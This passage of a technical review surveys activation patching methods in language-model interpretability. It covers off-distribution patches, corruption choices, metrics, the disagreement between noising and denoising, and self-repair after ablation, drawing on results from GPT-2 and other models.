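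The general proof concerns sets of activations that contain the result of every possible patch between their members. Such a set must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately, because any combination can be built by copying in one coordinate at a time from members that have the chosen values. Knowing one coordinate therefore never rules out a value of another. Among convex sets (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Real activations are correlated, so some patches will leave the set of natural activations, although the theorem doesn't show how many will or how far outside it they will land.

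Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence for three methods on language models: adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions to patch. They compared altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one cloud must travel to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this divergence doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

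Li and Janson argue that judging an intervention by whether it produces off-distribution activations is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. A neuron's value is often almost fully determined by the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any intervention creates a combination that the network never produces, and many of these combinations have no effect later in the network. However, a natural activation can still make the network treat one input as another. Distance from the natural activations is therefore a warning sign, but the experimenter still has to find out how the intervention affects the result.

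### Harmless divergence and hidden pathways

Some divergence does not affect the output. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged, because W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this to the whole remaining calculation and call the set of changes that never affect the output the behavioural null-space. These changes do not undermine a claim about the output, but they may mislead someone studying the steps in between.

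Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues build a small example with three units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, and the experimenter patches the class B activations by adding the average difference between A and B.

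| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched activations now count as class A, but in the first case the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the output couldn't detect this, and might take the result as confirmation that the added direction is how the network represents the class.

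Grant and colleagues suggest two safeguards: checking which units become active, and projecting the patched activation back onto the region between natural class A activations. Projection removes the effect in the first case, but with their numbers it would also remove it in the second, where only a familiar unit is active. The projected point is halfway between the two natural A activations, where the score is zero. Checking the units is more informative here, though it would be harder in a network with millions of them.

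A patch can also have a dormant effect that appears only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, another input can push the network towards a class C. Without the patch, this input never produces C at values below 1. With the patch, it produces C at any value above 0.75, because unit 3 already pushes the network partway towards C. Tests at or below 0.75 would miss this change.

### Reducing divergence in training

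For methods that learn what to patch, Grant and colleagues add a penalty for unnatural results, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose that a patch should make the activation represent a particular combination of values. The experimenter finds natural inputs that really have this combination and averages their activations to get a target h*. The penalty on the patched activation ĥ is

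½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

which is small when ĥ is close to the target and points in the same direction. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the ordinary DAS loss, which rewards patches that produce the predicted behaviour.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving the penalty a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering the method's accuracy. On artificial data, training with only a version of the penalty, instead of the ordinary loss, cut the earth mover's distance along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% with either loss. The directions learned with the penalty version also gave higher accuracy on unfamiliar classes. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. But the runs used three combinations of losses, so other effects of the losses may explain part of this relationship.

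The penalty requires the experimenter to know which natural inputs have the right combination of values. For the language model, the researchers had to generate suitable inputs specially. The penalty also reduces all divergence, harmless or harmful, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes the same criticism. It modifies a real model by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, which provides known cases of harmful interventions for scoring detectors.

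Existing detectors are fairly crude. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures how far a patched activation is from the average of natural ones, allowing for how much they vary in each direction. It flags distances above 2. A flagged patch counts as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output, and as harmless otherwise. Under this rule, a dormant change passes as harmless and a real effect can count as spurious. The threshold is also doubtful, because if activations are normally distributed with 768 dimensions, a natural activation is typically about 28 from the average. Unless the software rescales the distance, it would flag almost everything.

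Grant and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which the experimenter isolates the part of the patched activation that nearby natural activations can't account for, adds it to many other natural activations, and checks whether the output changes. This can expose a dormant effect, but only if the test includes a context where the effect appears.

### Gaussian noise and swapped names

The corrupted input raises the same problem at the start of the network. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to corrupt an input. Gaussian noise corruption adds large random numbers to the embeddings of the important words. Token replacement swaps these words for similar ones, so the corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence.

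On the indirect object task, one experiment corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary". Another corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", either by adding noise or by replacing them with two unrelated names. Both experiments then restored the clean output of one attention head at a time. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Each result is an average over 500 prompts.

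| Corrupted words | Corruption | Score | Heads found to help | Heads found to hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John" | Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
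| First "John" and "Mary" | Swap | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Swap | Probability | 9.9 | None |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First "John" and "Mary" | Noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

Head 0.10 is a duplicate-token head and should help, but it appeared to hurt when the input was corrupted with noise and the score was probability. The noise largely destroyed the head's usual attention to the first "John", perhaps because a head in the first layer reads the noisy embeddings directly.

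Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network off distribution, and they offer two further pieces of evidence. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise, they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). This is weak evidence, because merely removing the information about which name was repeated might also split their attention. The second result is stronger evidence. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only 0.49 after noise, so the noise had disrupted something besides the information those heads carry.

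Noise can distort results in either direction. When Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise slightly below the usual level can leave the model able to give the right answer, so a patch has nothing to restore.

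Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimal constant in the same kind of fact-recall experiment. Restoring a window of five attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20.2% under noise. They chose the constant to make each recovery as large as possible, which partly explains the higher peaks. But it less easily explains why the average effect of apparently unimportant windows, centred on layers 15 to 23, fell from 7.0% under noise to 1.7% with the constant.

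### Which words to change

The largest differences in the table come from the choice of which words to corrupt. Corrupting the second "John" revealed three of the four S-inhibition heads and only one name mover. Corrupting the other two names, with logit difference as the score, revealed all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. All these heads belong to the published circuit, so neither result is a false attribution, but someone who ran only one experiment would miss several roles.

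Different corrupted prompts change different information. The original sentence names Mary, then John, then John again. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps the first two names in place but changes which of them is repeated. Changing the first two names alters the words that the name movers have to copy. Heimersheim and Nanda list other possibilities. If the corrupted prompt exchanges the two names throughout, so that it names John, then Mary, then Mary again, the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John" but is still the first name in the sentence. Patching between this prompt and the original can therefore find components that carry the name itself, but not ones that carry only its position.

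They recommend small changes to the input for discovering what each component does, and broad ones, such as changing every name, for confirming a complete circuit. When studying a single component, it makes sense to run several narrow corruptions, because which of them identify the component and which don't is evidence about its role.

### Probability and logit difference

The choice of score explains why head 11.10, a negative name mover, disappears from the second row of the table. After the swap, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a head that suppresses "Mary" can't lower this by more than 0.03, because a probability can't go below zero. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. With noise, the starting probability was 0.13, which left more room to fall. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones,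 the starting probability dropped to 0.0005 and neither negative head was detectable by probability. Both were still detectable by logit difference, which has no lower limit.

The effect of a logit change on probability also depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit of an answer multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 30% to 76%. A component can therefore make the same contribution to the residual stream and receive very different scores, depending on what the rest of the network has already contributed.

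Heimersheim and Nanda describe the limitations of other metrics. The logarithm of the probability works better for small values, but it hardly changes once the right answer is already very likely. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so the one component whose contribution is just enough to change that answer can appear responsible for the whole effect. KL divergence detects any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task.

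Logit difference is the best default for this task, although a patch that simply damages the network can raise it. Reporting the two logits separately makes this easy to check. Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several scores, which takes little extra work once the network has run, and they treat agreement among the scores as stronger evidence. However, the scores can agree even when the corrupted input is bad, because they all come from the same run.

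### What to report

When prompts differ in length, the average activation at the last position of the longest prompt may come from that prompt alone, in which case mean ablation there reveals which prompt it was. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions. They also left the start-of-text token's activation unchanged, because it is the same for every input and heads often attend to that token when nothing else is relevant. Replacing the activation with zero would disrupt the network without removing any information.

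| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Replacement value | The kind of ablation; the inputs behind any average, resample or optimal constant; the treatment of token positions and the start token; for an optimal constant, the training procedure and results on separate prompts; and the result with at least one other replacement |
| Corrupted input | Example pairs; which words changed and what stayed the same; the noise level, if any; the network's scores on both inputs before patching; and results for other informative corruptions |
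| Metric | The formula, the answers compared and any rescaling; the separate logits; the rule for calling a component important; and any disagreement between scores |
| Off-distribution activations | The distance from natural activations, with a natural-to-natural comparison; whether the divergence affects later calculations; and results in contexts other than the one used to find the effect |

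## Why removing and restoring a component give different answers

After choosing a corrupted input and a metric, an experimenter still has to choose between noising (breaking the clean run) and denoising (repairing the corrupted one). Both exchange the same two activations, but they measure different quantities, so their effects can differ widely without either being wrong. For head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, the two effects are 0.29 and 2.58 logits.

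### Four runs of the network

Comparing removal with restoration takes four runs. We write Y(a, b) for the network's score when the network runs on input a and the component's activation comes from input b, where 1 is the clean input and 0 is the corrupted one.

| Run | Input to the network | Component's activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y(1,1) |
| Noising | Clean | Corrupted | Y(1,0) |
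| Denoising | Corrupted | Clean | Y(0,1) |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted | Y(0,0) |

noising effect = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

denoising effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

The rest of the network runs on the clean input when we remove a component (noising) and on the corrupted input when we restore it (denoising). The two tests can therefore give different answers when the component's effect depends on the activity of other components.

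| What the right answer needs | Y(1,1) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,1) | Y(0,0) | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the component and the rest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two cases as an AND gate and an OR gate. They suggest that AND structures arise in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when several heads can do the same job. Noising misses a component in an OR structure because the rest of the network still produces the answer. Denoising misses one in an AND structure because the other necessary part is still corrupted.

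An invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows why the answers differ. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising, which puts corrupted activations into the clean run, finds the two words' embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising, which restores clean activations in the corrupted run, finds only the neuron when applied to one component at a time. Restoring the head alone doesn't help because "Peace" is still missing, but the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps.

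Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this pattern to classify connections in GPT-2 small. They searched for the indirect object circuit once by noising and once by denoising, keeping about the same number of connections each time. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did, as expected when contributions add up. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from components with the same role, while the AND connections usually came from components with different roles. This supports the interpretation, but the labels are poor evidence of how common each structure is in the network, because the number of connections of each type depended on the search method. One method found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while another found far more ADDER connections.

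Noising and denoising can also disagree outside language models. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) patched a network that receives an image of a galaxy and measurements of its brightness. The corrupted input kept the brightness measurements but used another galaxy's image. The two methods agreed for block 1 but not for later blocks. Noising any one of the later blocks removed at most 3.6% of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores, so someone who used only noising might have concluded that none of them mattered.

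### The interaction effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the disagreement using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the routes by which it acts. They call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE). The difference between them is the interaction (INT):

NIE = PIE + INT

INT = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) − Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)

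In the AND case, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 and the pure effect is 0, so the noising effect is 0 + 1 = 1. In the OR case, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 and the pure effect is 1, so the noising effect is 1 − 1 = 0. A positive interaction means the component contributes more when the rest of the network has the clean input, and a negative one means it contributes less.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "pure indirect effect" for what Judea Pearl originally defined as the natural indirect effect. Denoising measures this effect, which travels only through the component while everything that bypasses it stays corrupted. A network rarely operates under that condition, so the pure effect isn't necessarily the component's true effect.

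### Why interactions can arise at any component

A transformer's residual stream carries information past every component through skip connections. Let h be one component's output and r everything else in the stream at that point, including the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Later layers receive the sum r + h. Patching changes h but not r, so later layers process the patched h together with the original r.

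Suppose that r and h are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the later layers square their sum. The four scores are then:

Y(1,1) = 4, Y(1,0) = 1, Y(0,1) = 1, Y(0,0) = 0

The noising effect is 3, the denoising effect is 1 and the interaction is 2. If the later layers passed on the sum without squaring it, the scores would be 2, 1, 1 and 0, and both effects would be 1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version. Let δ_h and δ_r be the changes in h and r between the corrupted and clean inputs, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. Then

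INT = δ_hᵀ H δ_r

In the example, this is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. The interaction is zero if either the component's output or everything that bypasses the component is the same on both inputs. It is also zero if the later calculation adds the two contributions separately, as any linear calculation does. Networks compiled from short programs, which researchers often use as test cases, mostly meet this last condition. Trained transformers generally don't, because attention, MLP blocks and the rescaling steps are all nonlinear.

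The interaction can be small even when noising a component has a much larger effect. In GPT-2 small, the circuit's three last-layer heads had average interactions of about 0.02 logits or less, although noising head 11.10 changed the logit difference by 0.83. The interactions are probably small because only one MLP block and the final rescaling come after these heads.

### Which heads each ranking misses

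Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt had the same template as its clean partner but all new names, with none repeated. The table gives results in logits for ten of the circuit's 26 heads. Rank 1 is the most helpful head, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (PIE) | Interaction | Noising effect (NIE) | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
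|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
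| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising gives low ranks to heads that copy the name. Head 9.9 falls from first to twelfth, and the four backup heads that most resemble name movers fall from between 4th and 12th to between 15th and 128th. Keeping the top 26 heads would still include three of those four. The worst error is that noising ranks 9.6, a name mover, among the most harmful heads in the network. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, removed heads in many combinations and also found that 9.6 can make the prediction worse in some of them, although it helps in others.

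Noising puts all nine heads that detect the repeated name (the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads) in the top 26, while denoising puts only 5.5 of them there. This is because the corrupted prompts contain neither "Mary" nor "John", so a restored signal that "John" is repeated has little to act on, and the name movers have neither name to copy.

The effects vary a lot from prompt to prompt, so these averages are precise only because they were taken over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

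### How the prompts change the agreement

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the two rankings on other tasks, using the rank correlation over all heads (1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship). In the greater-than task, the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15" with a later year, and the corrupted prompt changes the first year to one ending in 01.

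| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
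| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The lowest correlations may exaggerate the practical problem, because they give equal weight to the many heads that hardly affect the task. But the indirect object results show large disagreements about important heads too.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the prompts. A small change to the input makes δ_h and δ_r small, which limits the interaction. When they gradually moved the patched activation of six heads from its clean value to its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

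Symmetry could also explain part of the agreement. When swapping the names turns one valid prompt into another, either prompt can serve as the clean one. Exchanging their roles also exchanges the right and wrong answers, which reverses the sign of the interaction. If a dataset contains both orders equally often, the average interaction is zero even if individual prompts have large ones. Reporting the spread across prompts as well as the average would distinguish the two explanations.

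Noising and denoising can agree and still miss components. When the names are swapped, noising would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second under noising when all the names are changed instead.

### Patching and weight ablation

Patching and ablation can also disagree when there is no interaction. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares activation patching with an edit to the weights that stops a component from writing in certain directions on any input. The theorem concerns an idealised network with a score

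s(x) = s₀(x) + β₁α₁(x) + β₂α₂(x) + …

whose sign determines the answer. Here αᵢ(x) is how strongly component i writes its fixed direction on input x, βᵢ is how much that direction moves the score, and s₀ covers everything else. This assumes that the components' contributions add up, that removing one leaves the others unchanged, and that the score is a linear function of their sum.

Take two inputs, A with a positive score and B with a negative one. Patching component i from A into B changes B's score by

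βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))

while ablating the component changes it by

−βᵢαᵢ(B)

Patching measures how much a component's output differs between two inputs, while ablation measures how large that output is on one of them. Either measurement can be large when the other is small. For example, if a component writes the same large value on both inputs, patching it has no effect, but ablating it has a large one.

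Conversely, patching a component can change the answer even when ablating it does not. Suppose that B's score is −1 and that each of several components has β = 1, α(A) = 1 and α(B) = −0.5. Patching any one of them raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, so each is sufficient to change the answer. Ablating any one raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, and the answer stays the same, so none is necessary for the original answer.

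Removing and restoring a component give different answers because they use different replacement values. Patching substitutes the value from the other input, while ablation sets the removed directions to zero. Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy among the components, but the same numbers produce it with only one component. Editing weights instead of activations isn't the cause either, because Khemais also proves that removing the same directions from a single component's activation has the same effect on any given input as editing the weights.

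Khemais found a similar gap in a small transformer trained to look up values in a short list. A marker indicated whether the query showed the real key or a stand-in for it. Patching the first layer's MLP block from one type of query to the other gave a median recovery of 1.04 and changed the top answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the weights of the same block left 57% of answers correct. The gap can therefore occur in a trained network, but such a small example is little evidence of how often it occurs in language models.

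### Using the interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against subtracting the interaction and ranking heads by the pure effect alone, because the pure effect misses the heads that detect repetition. They treat the interaction as useful information about a component. Anyone who has already patched in both directions can calculate it without extra runs, and a large value indicates that the component's apparent importance depends on the state of the rest of the network.

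The combination of pure effect and interaction also hints at a head's role. Name movers have a positive pure effect and a negative interaction. Heads that detect repetition have almost no pure effect and a positive interaction. Negative name movers have a negative pure effect and a positive interaction. But researchers already knew these roles from earlier work, and the patterns may be harder to interpret in a network whose components don't fall into clear groups.

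Researchers also have no established threshold for when an interaction is large enough to worry about. Khemais tested 39 combinations of ablated components in five small transformers. For each combination, Khemais predicted the edited network's score by treating the components as independent, then measured the gap between the predicted and real scores. Larger gaps tended to accompany worse predictions of the network's answers (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cut-off that separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed to do so across all 39.

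### What only group tests can reveal

A head's interaction combines its relationships with everything else in the network. To find out which components are responsible, an experimenter has to patch them together. For two components A and B,

joint noising effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is the change in one component's noising effect, measured as the drop in score, once the other has been corrupted. In the AND case, where the answer needs both A and B, corrupting either one lowers the score by 1 and corrupting both still lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. In the OR case, where either is enough, corrupting only one has no effect and corrupting both lowers the score by 1, so it is +1. These signs are the reverse of what the earlier discussion of these cases might suggest.

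Vaidyanathan and colleagues found examples of both in real networks. In GPT-2 small, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a repetition-detecting head had negative cross-interactions, as expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on the signal from the repetition-detecting heads. On the greater-than task, ablating the layer 1 MLP block lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 block lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops, so each block partly compensates for the loss of the other.

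Single-head interactions did not reliably predict these relationships. Head 10.2 has a small interaction of −0.07, but its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the researchers also corrupted the three name movers. Head 10.10 has a larger interaction of −0.37, but its effect hardly changed. The negative name movers and the heads that detect repetition both have positive interactions, yet their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 halved the harm done by both negative name movers.

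Patching in corrupted activations for the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads corrupted on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Corrupting only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads normally favour the correct name. Once the circuit was corrupted, however, corrupting them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08, so they were then favouring the wrong name. Measured as a drop in the logit difference, the effect of corrupting the outside heads therefore changed from 1.44 to −1.08. This change of −2.52 is the cross-interaction between the two groups, and testing either group alone would not reveal it.

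Testing single components in an intact network cannot reveal all of their roles. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. For example, suppose a network outputs the larger of p and b, with p = 2 and b = 1, and ignores a third component n, which also equals 1. Changing b or n slightly, or setting either one to zero, does not affect the output. But if p is set to zero, the output is 1 and depends entirely on b, the backup.

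Testing pairs may not be enough either. Aghilar and colleagues consider a network that reports whether an odd number of three random bits are 1. Knowing only two of the bits, whichever two they are, gives no information about the answer. Some standard measures of pairwise interaction are zero for every pair, and others give each pair a score of 1/4 or −1/4, which wrongly suggests that two bits interact without the third.

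Testing every group is impossible in practice. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and even the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Gong and colleagues reduce the work by removing one chosen group and measuring how much this increases the effect of ablating each remaining component. The number of runs grows linearly with the number of components, but the experimenter has to know which group to remove first.

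## When other components compensate for an ablation

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads, which compensate when the name movers are ablated. When Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

When other components change their contributions and offset part of the damage from an ablation, researchers call it self-repair. Self-repair makes the ablated component look less important than it is. The backup heads are also easy to miss, because they do much less while the main heads are intact. When Gong and colleagues ablated the main heads, called name movers, together with the backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

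The backups' increased contribution doesn't prove that they keep the score up. To test this, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the clean run, so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is only about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had gained, perhaps because other components changed in their place.

### Direct and total effects

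A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the right answer's logit through the residual stream, with all later components held fixed. Its total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter ablates it and lets the later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

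Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This measure is less useful for heads that act mainly through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads, because they have little direct effect to repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the total and direct effects of ablating whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

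They then measured every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation, and found two kinds of compensation. In their examples, a later attention layer raised the answer's logit more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, lowered it less. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where the two kinds together restored about 70% of the loss. For layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the lost direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variation across prompts.

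Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for it, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can still work without them.

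### Rescaling and late neurons

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The rest of the model compensated for the ablation of many heads in later layers, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct next token's logit rose after the ablation.

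Part of the compensation came from LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits. This step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains is amplified. If no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

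If the original logit is 10, the ablated head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Rescaling has offset 0.19 of the lost 0.5, even though the outputs of later heads and neurons have not changed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They describe this as a rough indication because some ratios were so extreme that they limited each one to between 0 and 100%. They also describe the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair offset 60% of a head's effect and rescaling offset 30%, rescaling would account for half of the self-repair.

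Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the compensation to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They call this anti-erasure. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008, offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

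Rushing and Nanda warn that many cases of self-repair may be uninteresting side effects of pushing a network into states it never normally reaches. They had assumed that the models were repairing themselves "intentionally" until they found the rescaling effect. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most, or freezing the LayerNorm divisor at its clean value. When Gong and colleagues froze it, about 80% of the growth in the backup name movers' ablation effects remained. Rescaling therefore explains little of that case, although the zero ablation may have put the network off distribution in other ways.

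### Ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. In their view, later components respond to an earlier one in fixed proportion, whether or not anyone ablates it, and an ablation only makes this response visible.

Their method needs pairs of prompts with opposite answers. Let a be the earlier component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Replacing the activation with any value v then amounts to a dose

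λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

which is 1 for the clean value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for the partner's value. The claim is that a later unit r contributes

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the drop in the score when the experimenter sets the earlier component to the chosen dose on both prompts and replaces the later unit's activation with its activation on the partner prompt. The slope γ describes how the later unit responds to the earlier component, and "own" is what the later unit contributes at the midpoint.

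Suppose the earlier activation is 6 on the original prompt and 2 on its partner, so m = 4 and Δ = −4. The later unit has own = −0.2 and γ = −0.5.

| Replacement | Value | Dose | Later unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 6 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Average over a dataset | 5 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Partner's value | 2 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | Outside the range the formula covers |

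Setting the activation to the midpoint raises the later unit's contribution by 0.5. An experimenter who ran only that ablation would record the increase as self-repair, even though the unit followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57% of the score, and intervened on these neurons at different doses. They had selected the other units in advance because their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". Of the 81 selected units that could respond, 68 had a dose-response slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

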